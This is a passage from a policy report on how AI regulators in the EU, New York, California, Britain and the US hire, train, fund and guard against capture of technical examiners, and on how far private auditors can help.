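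A single staffing target based on this calculation could be too low or too high. The calculation leaves out the time examiners spend reading incident reports, answering developers' objections and preparing evidence for lawyers. But a regulator that mainly reviewed developers' own evaluations would save most of the time it includes. The EU's AI Office planned to hire another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. It wanted them partly to run a "sandbox", in which companies can try out AI systems under official guidance, so they may do little to reduce the workload of the people who supervise frontier developers.

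### New York and California

New York split the work between two offices, both of which were still hiring within weeks of the law's start on 1 January 2027.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers large developers and receives their incident reports. It will also publish a yearly report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the law took effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school.

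Compliance officers prepare a company's answers to its regulators, so Gilman should know how a firm decides what to disclose and how it words awkward facts. Understanding this is part of an evasion specialist's job. He would still need an engineer to tell him whether a developer's account of a training run was plausible. DIGIT may have hired or borrowed one since. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which has experienced examiners because it supervises banks and insurers, but it is unknown whether any of them help DIGIT.

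On 17 November New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help other investigators in her office and propose policy, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. In September the office had pointed tech workers to its whistleblower portal.

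Large developers must fund the state's oversight. DIGIT can fine them for certain failures to disclose information or pay, but the Attorney General brings the lawsuits over false or misleading statements. So someone at DIGIT will often have to notice that a report looks wrong and convince the Attorney General's lawyers that it is worth pursuing. If each office assumes the other has engineers, both may fail to hire them. A shared technical team would avoid this, and the public descriptions of the two offices don't rule one out.

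In California, the officials who review incident reports work for the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Their number, names and professions are unknown. Emergency planners know how to coordinate a response once people are in danger, but have much less reason to know whether a developer's "short and plain statement" leaves out the most important part of an incident. The Office would need technical help to judge that.

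### Britain and the United States

Britain has the opposite problem from New York. AISI can't make a developer hand over a model, but its published work on evaluations shows its technical skill. Less than three months after it was founded, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

Voss's figure of more than 150 staff dates from December 2024 and includes people who don't test models. Transformer contrasted an initial £100 million for AISI with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office. AISI's size and reputation help it persuade developers to cooperate, because they can learn from its tests. That incentive is weakest for developers with something to hide, which are the ones a regulator most needs to examine.

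The American centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles alone cost about $360,000, so CAISSI's whole budget would cover only 27 tests of that size.

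The centre's budget has not changed for three years, even though the models it tests have changed. A bill in Congress would double the budget. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for the centre to get more money.

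The centre has had three leaders in quick succession. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns within days of hiring him, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman is now acting director and also runs the centre's parent agency. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he took over the agency, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

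Governments can differ in how they treat experience at an AI company. The EU hired Möller from Google, but the US administration removed Burns because of his job at Anthropic. The administration was in dispute with Anthropic at the time, so its decision may be weak evidence of how it would treat someone from another laboratory.

In October The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November officials at the centre had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

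Critics fear that political appointees could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders would now struggle to tell, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre's scientists may be as skilled as before, but without their reports, other researchers can't check their methods and state regulators in New York or California can't use their results.

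### Which checks could each body make?

The next table lists the evidence that each body has the skills for the three checks described earlier.

| Body | Compute | Evaluations | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Commission wrote detailed rules for counting compute | Staff from research and industry; a scientific adviser; ENISA's tests | Many cybersecurity specialists |
| New York | Unknown | Unknown | Lawyers who can pursue a late or misleading report |
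| California | Unknown | Unknown | An emergency agency reviews reports; technical skills unknown |
| UK AISI | Unknown | Extensive published research | Dealt with an incident in its own tests in July 2026 |
| US CAISSI | Unknown | Tests unreleased models; chose the subject of a chemistry benchmark | Unknown |

Evaluation skills are the most visible, but the bodies that have published the most testing work have no power to punish a false report. Compute skills are the hardest to find. The Commission's worked examples show that someone there understands the arithmetic, but writing a rule for counting synthetic data takes different skills from searching a developer's job logs for a missing project. No body is publicly known to employ a forensic accountant or a power analyst for AI work, though a regulator could probably borrow one from elsewhere in its government for a single case.

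Specialists in detecting evasion are just as hard to identify because few job titles mention the skill. A former tax inspector might be listed as a "policy officer". Regulators could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of staff in each profession, as the US Antitrust Division does, without naming anyone. They might hesitate because a developer that learned its regulator had only one statistician would know which parts of its report the regulator was least likely to check closely.

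## How can a regulator recruit, train and keep such people?

Most of the specialists described so far could earn far more at the companies they would be examining. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base salaries in US dollars:

| Employer | Technical staff | Policy and legal staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | $49,000–$101,000 |
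| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | – |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, sometimes over $724,000 | $199,000–$290,000 |

An engineer at the top of the EU's scale earns less than half as much as one at the bottom of the companies' scale. The comparison leaves out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary, but EU officials pay very little tax, as Transformer points out. The company figures are rough because they come from websites where employees report their own pay.

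Matching AISI's pay would not cost the EU much. Raising 40 technical salaries at the AI Office from $80,000 to $150,000 would cost an extra $2.8 million a year, about 5% of the office's reported budget. The obstacle is the Commission's pay scale, which also covers thousands of other officials. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the scale leaves little room to attract people from the private sector. The US Congress solved a similar problem by taking its financial regulators off the ordinary federal pay scale, giving more freedom over pay to the banking agencies in 1989 and to the SEC in 2002.

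AI researchers have reasons besides low pay to avoid government jobs. About 15% of Americans work in government, but only about 5% of those with a doctorate in AI do, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models the way regulators certify aircraft. It cites a 2020 study in which AI researchers ranked government below universities and industry for career growth, colleagues and the chance to pursue their own research interests.

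A regulator can make its jobs more attractive to scientists without raising salaries. AISI's scientists publish much of their work, so they keep a reputation that other employers can see. Scientists who joined an agency that kept all its research confidential would give up that reputation as well as higher pay. A regulator could also offer them access to unpublished results from several competing companies, which no developer can.

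### Slow hiring and the EU's nationality rule

Transformer reported in September 2025 that the AI Office took several months to hire someone, and that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The candidates with the best alternatives are probably the first to drop out. If 15% of the remaining candidates dropped out each month, 38% would be left after six months.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many European AI specialists move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer AI hubs such as London and Paris to Brussels. EU employment rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement for temporary and contract staff, so the Commission could hire a few non-EU specialists without a new law. It might hesitate because they would handle developers' secrets and,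 in some cases, information that could help someone build a weapon.

Pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slows hiring further. Baneth doubts that any written rule requires this and thinks it reflects a political wish for a diverse staff. A policy department of several hundred people can balance nationalities fairly easily, but a safety unit of about 40 that needs a virologist may have only one suitable applicant.

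### What Britain did differently

AISI belongs to an ordinary government department, but its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". It can also pay more than the civil service normally does. Its advertisements for technical posts have listed a standard salary plus a separate "technical talent allowance", so the department didn't have to raise everyone else's pay. AISI has used this freedom narrowly. As the table shows, its lowest technical salary is above the EU's highest, while its policy staff earn less than they might in Brussels.

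AISI also says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way.

A regulator that copied these rules might not get the same results, because some researchers would want its jobs less even at the same salary. AISI's scientists test unreleased models and publish research, and they have no law to enforce. A regulator's examiners spend more of their time reviewing other people's paperwork and may have to defend their findings in court.

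### Short tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily make more money in the private sector. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American testing centre was then called, to be able to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Canada has a similar plan to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service.

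An engineer might accept a large pay cut for two years but not for twenty. She would also arrive with recent knowledge of how developers work, which a permanent official gradually loses. But the agency has to keep refilling her post. If it has 20 two-year posts, it must fill ten every year. If each post stays empty for four months between holders, about three of the 20 will be vacant at any time.

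Newcomers also need time to learn the law, the rules of evidence and the agency's procedures. If that takes six months, it uses up a quarter of a two-year tour but only about 6% of an eight-year career. Tours therefore suit people who can be useful almost immediately, such as an evaluation scientist who reruns tests. They suit an investigator less well, because she may leave before her case reaches court.

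Short tours also mean that many examiners will be looking for their next job while they examine their likeliest employers.

### How rare does the expertise have to be?

If every examiner needs experience at a frontier laboratory, even a regulator with AISI's freedoms may not get enough of them. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, came close to this view in 2024 when they argued that the AI Office needed staff from world-class talent pools "at all levels, from scientific advisors to policy officers". Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher formerly at DeepMind, made a related argument to Transformer, saying that officials who set compute thresholds or decide what auditors should be able to check need to understand in detail how companies train and release models.

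*Certified Safe* considers the opposite possibility, that only senior supervisors, especially those who decide on approvals, might need rare technical skill if trusted developers ran automated evaluations for the regulator. The regulator would also build up private knowledge from past cases, call in academics for particular projects, and have few models to assess at once. But the part of the US Federal Aviation Administration that certifies aircraft employs over 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The report says it is hard to imagine an agency checking complex AI experiments reliably without significant expertise of its own, and it ends by calling the problem "blurry".

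Concentrating expertise at the top works better for approving honest reports than for catching false ones. Suppose junior examiners read every report and flag 30% of the false ones, and a senior expert recognises 90% of those they flag. The detection rate is 27%, and an infallible senior expert would raise it only to 30%. If the junior examiners learned to flag 60%, the detection rate with the original expert would double to 54%. The junior examiner who first reads a training log has to notice that it shows too few chip failures, because the senior expert will probably never open it unless she flags it.

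Not everybody on the team needs to have trained a frontier model. A forensic accountant can match chip invoices to a developer's accounts, and a digital forensic examiner can check timestamps. But the team also needs somebody with AI laboratory experience to read the raw evidence alongside them, rather than relying on their summary. Agencies in other fields have taught much of the other expertise to recruits who lacked it.

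### How other regulators train examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts new inspectors through a formal qualification programme before they can inspect on their own. This includes the resident inspectors at power plants. The agency's inspection manual divides the programme into stages:

1. Recruits study the agency's rules and the basics of inspection, visit plants with qualified inspectors, and earn a basic certificate. They can then do limited work under supervision.
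2. They take courses in reactor technology, including practice on control-room simulators at a training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They also complete a list of set tasks on the job, and somebody senior signs off each one.
3. A board of experienced staff questions them in person before the agency grants full qualification.

The whole programme can take up to about two years. Many recruits already have an engineering degree or have worked with reactors, often in the navy.

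American bank examiners take longer to train but can start with less experience. The three main federal banking agencies hire many of them straight from university as trainees or assistant examiners. The recruits alternate between courses and real examinations, where a trainee might review a sample of loans while an experienced examiner checks her conclusions. As she improves, she takes on harder subjects and larger parts of the examination. She then has to pass a test to be "commissioned", which qualifies her to lead an examination and sign the report. It usually takes three to five years to become commissioned.

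An AI regulator could borrow the basic pattern of courses, supervised casework and a final test. It could even build a cheap equivalent of the reactor simulator by having each trainee train a small language model. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

An H100 chip at 40% utilisation would need 84 hours for this training run, which would cost about $170 at $2 an hour. The trainee would see what a job log, a saved copy of a model and a utilisation figure look like. Her supervisor could then alter another trainee's records and ask her to find the changes. A run this small would not teach her what goes wrong when 20,000 chips run together, so she would still need to learn that from somebody who had seen it.

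The long training that bank examiners receive is hard to copy for AI examiners, because AI models change faster than bank loans. A trainee who took four years to become a commissioned AI examiner would have begun by studying models that are no longer in use. The course should therefore focus on skills that last, such as statistics, interviewing, and tracing a number back to the record it came from. Examiners can learn current practice from short refresher courses and from colleagues on fixed-term appointments.

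The first group of trainees would also have nobody inside the agency to teach them. New York partly avoided this problem by using existing staff. People at the Department of Financial Services who knew about technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were working on the RAISE Act before DIGIT made its first full-time hire, according to the local radio station WRFA. They can teach an engineer how to conduct an examination, though they may know little about training runs.

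### A team for each developer

Once it has trained examiners, a regulator must decide how many to assign to each company. The Federal Reserve gives the largest American banks their own supervisory teams. In 2014 it had 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Each team spent most of its time reading its bank's internal reports, some of which arrived daily. The Federal Reserve also ran examinations that compared how several banks handled the same subject.

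An AI regulator with five developers to supervise would need the following number of people at the same ratio:

5 × 15 = 75 to 5 × 20 = 100

This doesn't include specialists the teams would share, such as virologists and power analysts, because one developer would not give them a full year's work. If the regulator employed two people in each of ten such fields, the total would be 95 to 120.

Training further raises the number of examiners a regulator must employ. If examiners stay for five years and take 18 months to qualify, only 70% of them are qualified at any time, so a regulator that needs 75 qualified examiners must employ about 107. If they stayed for ten years, it would need only 88. An agency can therefore recoup some of what it spends on keeping staff through lower recruitment costs.

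Gardhouse and colleagues report an estimate in the same range from the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The experts proposed 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the safety unit's work doesn't divide neatly among five developers. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that METR employs 30 people, although it works almost entirely on risks from AI agents.

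The Federal Reserve's ratio of supervisors to employees may not suit AI developers. JPMorgan Chase had about 240,000 employees in 2014, so a team of 20 meant one supervisor for every 12,000. At that rate, a developer with 6,000 employees would get half a supervisor, which is too few. Headcount is a poor guide to how much supervision a developer needs because a small research team can produce a dangerous model.

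The figure of 15 to 20 understates the total effort, because other agencies had their own examiners at the same banking groups as the Federal Reserve. Bank supervisors also have standard measures, such as how much of its own money a bank has available to absorb losses, while an AI examiner may first have to argue about what to measure. But a developer has fewer kinds of business than a large bank, and software can do some of the reading. A regulator could sensibly start with five people per developer and a larger shared pool, then move people to wherever the backlog grows.

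### Making developers pay

At an assumed $250,000 per employee, a staff of 100 would cost $25 million a year. Many regulators get this money from the companies they oversee. The New York department that houses DIGIT already charges banks and insurers for supervision, and the RAISE Act extends this approach to AI. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill lacked this provision and that California's law has nothing like it.

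The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which set the law's final wording, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. This seems to cover engineers DIGIT hires, but perhaps not those the Attorney General needs for a lawsuit. A developer that fails to pay may owe a penalty equal to the assessment. Failing to file an ownership statement, or to correct false information in it, carries a fine of $1,000 a day. At $365,000 a year, the fine would hardly deter a developer that wanted to hide an owner, but the law also bars it from operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

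The bill doesn't say what the shares should be in proportion to. Suppose five developers have to cover $25 million, and their yearly revenues range from $1 billion to $50 billion. Equal shares of $5 million would take 0.5% of the smallest company's revenue and 0.01% of the largest's. Shares proportional to revenue would be fairer to the smallest company. But if the five companies' revenues totaled $100 billion, the largest would pay half of the regulator's budget.

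It can be dangerous for a regulator to depend on money from the firms it oversees. Before the bank Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, it supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A US Senate investigation later found that the agency's examiners had recorded hundreds of serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency had done little about them. American banks could partly choose their regulator by changing their legal form, and a bank that switched took its fees with it. A developer that wants to do business in New York can't choose another regulator there, so depending on its contribution is less dangerous.

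Relying on fees can also give companies a say in how fast a regulator works. According to *Certified Safe*, fees provided $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024. The agency renegotiates its fee programmes with the industry every five years, and the agreements include deadlines for reviewing products. Moritz von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, links the fees to faster approvals and to more products later withdrawn for safety reasons, though the fees may not be the cause. As a precaution, legislators could set the AI levy themselves and not let developers bargain for quicker reviews in return.

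### How hiring from industry can lead to capture

Money can also influence individual examiners, above all those who come from a developer or hope to work for one. Von Knebel distinguishes three kinds of regulatory capture:

- Material capture works through money and jobs. An examiner might go easy on a company that could triple her salary next year.
- Cultural capture works through identity, status and friendship. She might trust a developer's safety team because they are her former colleagues, or because one of them is famous.
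- Informational capture works through what she gets to see. A developer can bury her in documents or send only the ones that support its case. If she can't check them independently, she may reach the developer's conclusion while trying to be fair.

Technical staff make a regulator less vulnerable to informational capture, since they can notice what is missing from the information a developer provides. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, METR's investigators saw that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was not a fair sample and obtained a better one. But the best source of such staff is industry, and hiring from it increases the risk of the other two kinds of capture. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would reduce that risk but become more vulnerable to informational capture.

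### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

The SEC is a useful place to test this because many of its lawyers leave for firms that defend clients against it, a pattern known as the "revolving door". In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007.

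They compared two theories. One is that law firms hire people for their contacts, so SEC lawyers would go easy on defendants to make friends. The other is that firms hire for skill, so SEC lawyers would be tough to show how good they are. The researchers counted a lawyer as tough if she won larger damages, referred the case for criminal prosecution, or charged the company's chief executive as well as the company.

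deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, an earlier version of the study, gave the figures. About 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC when the data ended, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The lawyers who joined firms with many SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. When the researchers compared a firm in the middle of their ranking for such work with one at the 75th percentile, the future employees of the more specialised firm had won 28% more in damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to have been involved in a case with criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive.

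These results fit the theory that firms hire for skill. The most able lawyers may have been both tougher and more likely to leave. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's law school and experience, and the result held. But they found weaker enforcement on some measures when lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, and when law firms employed many former SEC lawyers.

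In the same study, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were neither tougher nor more lenient than the others, though the sample was smaller. This may be the most encouraging finding for an AI regulator that wants to hire from laboratories.

However, the study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. This is a serious gap, because a lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour could have stopped the case before then. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached court. deHaan and colleagues acknowledged the gap and tried to test for such favours indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers have less choice about whether to bring a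 case that is in the news, so any favours in those cases should appear as weaker enforcement. They found no difference between these cases and others. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on the SEC's revolving door as inconclusive.

The gap matters even more for AI because an examiner makes her most important decisions early. She decides whether to ask for the full job log or accept the summary, and outsiders may never learn that she had a choice. She also has fewer possible employers than an SEC lawyer, who can apply to dozens of other law firms after angering one. Angering one of five AI developers would rule out a fifth of her possible employers. Developers may still prefer to hire examiners who find real problems, but the SEC study can't establish that.

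### Safeguards that don't drive people away

The best-known protection is a cooling-off period, which stops officials from working for, or representing, the companies they oversaw for some time after leaving. When Robert Khuzami, who had run enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent its clients before the agency for one year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report on the SEC's revolving door, adds that the agency exempted some senior employees from the rule altogether.

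A stricter rule would close these gaps but make recruitment harder. An engineer might earn $150,000 at a regulator when she could earn $330,000 at a developer. If the rule kept her out of every frontier developer for a year, and she earned $150,000 elsewhere, she would lose $180,000. Spread over a three-year stay at the regulator, that is like a pay cut of $60,000 a year, or 40%. The agency could pay her the difference, as some private employers do when they bar departing staff from joining competitors. It could also limit the ban to developers she had examined, which would give her less reason to please them and leave her free to join other developers.

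Shares in a former employer can give a recruit a conflict of interest before she starts the job. An engineer who owns $2 million of that stock would lose $100,000, close to the highest annual salary on the AI Office's pay scale, if a delayed launch cut its value by 5%. The NRC forbids its staff to own shares in companies on a list it publishes, and federal employees who have to sell investments to avoid a conflict can often postpone the tax on their gains.

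Selling shares is harder for people from AI companies, because many are private and restrict when employees can sell. State officials in New York also don't get the federal tax relief. If an engineer can't sell, the regulator should keep her away from that company and probably from its rivals, since their troubles could raise the value of her shares. That would leave her little examining to do until she sold, so a regulator should ask about shares before offering her a job.

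Rotation protects against cultural capture. Wills suggests moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, and the NRC has traditionally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. In a team of 15 with a five-year limit, three people would move each year. If each newcomer needed six months to learn how the developer worked, the team would lose a tenth of its working time, which seems acceptable. Rotation protects less against material capture, since supervisors could still hope for a job at any of the five developers.

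Peer review, in which examiners from another team or agency reread some of the files, costs less and doesn't limit anyone's career. It is most useful for the early decisions that the SEC study missed, if the reviewers see the cases an examiner closed as well as those she pursued. If an examiner wrongly closed 6 of her 60 files, a reviewer who read 12 of the 60 at random would have a 75% chance of picking at least one of the six, but would still need the skill to see the mistake. Reviewers from the same agency may also share the examiner's assumptions or want to work for the same developers. A regulator could ask another government's experts to review some files, if the law lets it share developers' secrets with them.

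## How much of the expertise can come from outside the regulator?

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists could rely on outsiders, such as private auditors, academics on an expert panel, or a developer's own employees. It could also use software to do some of the reading. All of these save work, but somebody at the regulator has to decide how much to trust them.

### The argument for private auditors

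Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks private organisations should audit frontier developers. In *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that the auditors will have to be "extreme technical experts". Such people expect salaries far above government scales and quick access to large amounts of computing power, and he says the law often stops agencies from moving that fast. The auditors will also have to invent new methods, such as continuous audits by AI, and he doubts that agencies would do this well. He thinks other countries would trust a private body more readily than part of the American government, and that this could spare developers some duplicate regulation.

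Under Ball's plan, the government would license the auditors. One might specialise in cyberattacks, another in biology, and a third in how developers use AI to build better AI. The government could require the largest developers to obtain a certificate, or reward those that did by protecting them from some lawsuits. He discloses that he was about to join OpenAI and that he has ties to Fathom, an organisation that works on such plans.

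Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, was more optimistic about government hiring. He noted that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited able staff, so he didn't treat hiring as a problem unique to government. He based his argument more on funding and trust. He wrote that the US office that enforces export controls on AI chips often had support from both parties, but Congress gave it too little money and it worked with outdated computers. He also expected developers to share secrets more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use them in a legal case. His newer claim about hiring fits Washington in 2026 better than London, where AISI has kept recruiting.

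Emergencies are another reason to use outsiders. The US government normally takes months to hire someone, but days matter in a crisis, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). The paper argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff at private-sector salaries would be far too expensive. It recommends ways to bring them in quickly in an emergency, and also says the government should build permanent capacity.

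### Why a regulator can't rely on auditors alone

Private auditors don't add to the supply of experts, at least at first, because they recruit from the same small group as the regulator and the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a new auditing industry is worth building for about five developers when government assessors could be faster and more independent. It also warns that compulsory government testing is only as strong as the agency that does it. In the plan it analysed, a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline.

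*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says both regulators and third parties should monitor developers closely. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. But somebody then has to judge whether a developer's methods satisfy the principle. The paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and calls for an urgent effort to build it up.

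Outside auditors can reduce the number of staff a regulator needs more easily than the range of skills those staff need. In the earlier example, a regulator needed about 68 people to carry out 100 assessments a year. If outside auditors did all of them and the regulator repeated one in ten, it would need about seven people for the repeats. Those seven would still have to cover biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The regulator would need other staff to read the reports on the other 90 assessments and decide which looked suspicious.

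### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

Of the three American states with laws for frontier developers, only Illinois requires outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards, though the field has few standards of its own so far.

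In Illinois, a developer must give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of audit, argues that outside assessments draw too little on private information, and this access addresses that problem. But the auditor mainly compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework, so a company that promises little could get a clean report. Ball accepts this criticism of his own plan, and answers that developers are currently best placed to write the first standards.

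McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. If each annual audit costs $2 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years, a harsh first report puts $8 million of future work at risk.

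California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state has recognised as expert. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising them and set procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an organisation employs people with enough technical expertise, according to GovBuddy's copy of the final text, *SB 813* (2026). It will need someone who can judge that expertise. It can consult academics, auditors and working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, but some of those people will have a stake in what it decides.

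Developers don't have to use any of these organisations. An audit carried out to a recognised standard counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless somebody proved otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons both to seek a certificate and to find a lenient auditor.

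The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with Californian law. From 2029, these auditors must be on a state register. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one safeguard. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply as soon as the audit ends. The state agency estimated that administering an earlier version of the law would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

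Developers have made voluntary promises too. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but can't be enforced in court.

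Evaluators embedded at a developer could be very useful to a regulator, because they might see the developer choose which test runs to report. An outsider has to reconstruct that decision months later. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they are allowed to tell the regulator what they see. They might also become less effective over time, because they would work beside the same people every day, and inspectors who keep returning to the same site tend to find fewer problems.

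| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The public can read the report; the Attorney General enforces the law | First audits due from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | State agency can suspend or remove it | Takes effect 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
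| California AB 1405 | Not set by this law | Not set by this law; auditors pay to register | State agency investigates complaints | Register due by 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators | Not set by law | Not set by law | No legal check | Pledged in September |
| White House accord | Not set by law | Not set by law | No legal check | Signed in September |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the state's law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General's lawyers will be able to tell whether a developer has published an audit report, but they would need technical help to recognise a bad one.

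### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire outside auditors since the 1990s. The auditors measured the factories' pollution and reported to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, as developers will in Illinois.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system with the regulator, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

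1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

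Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about 12% of the factories over the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had picked a passing number instead of measuring.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

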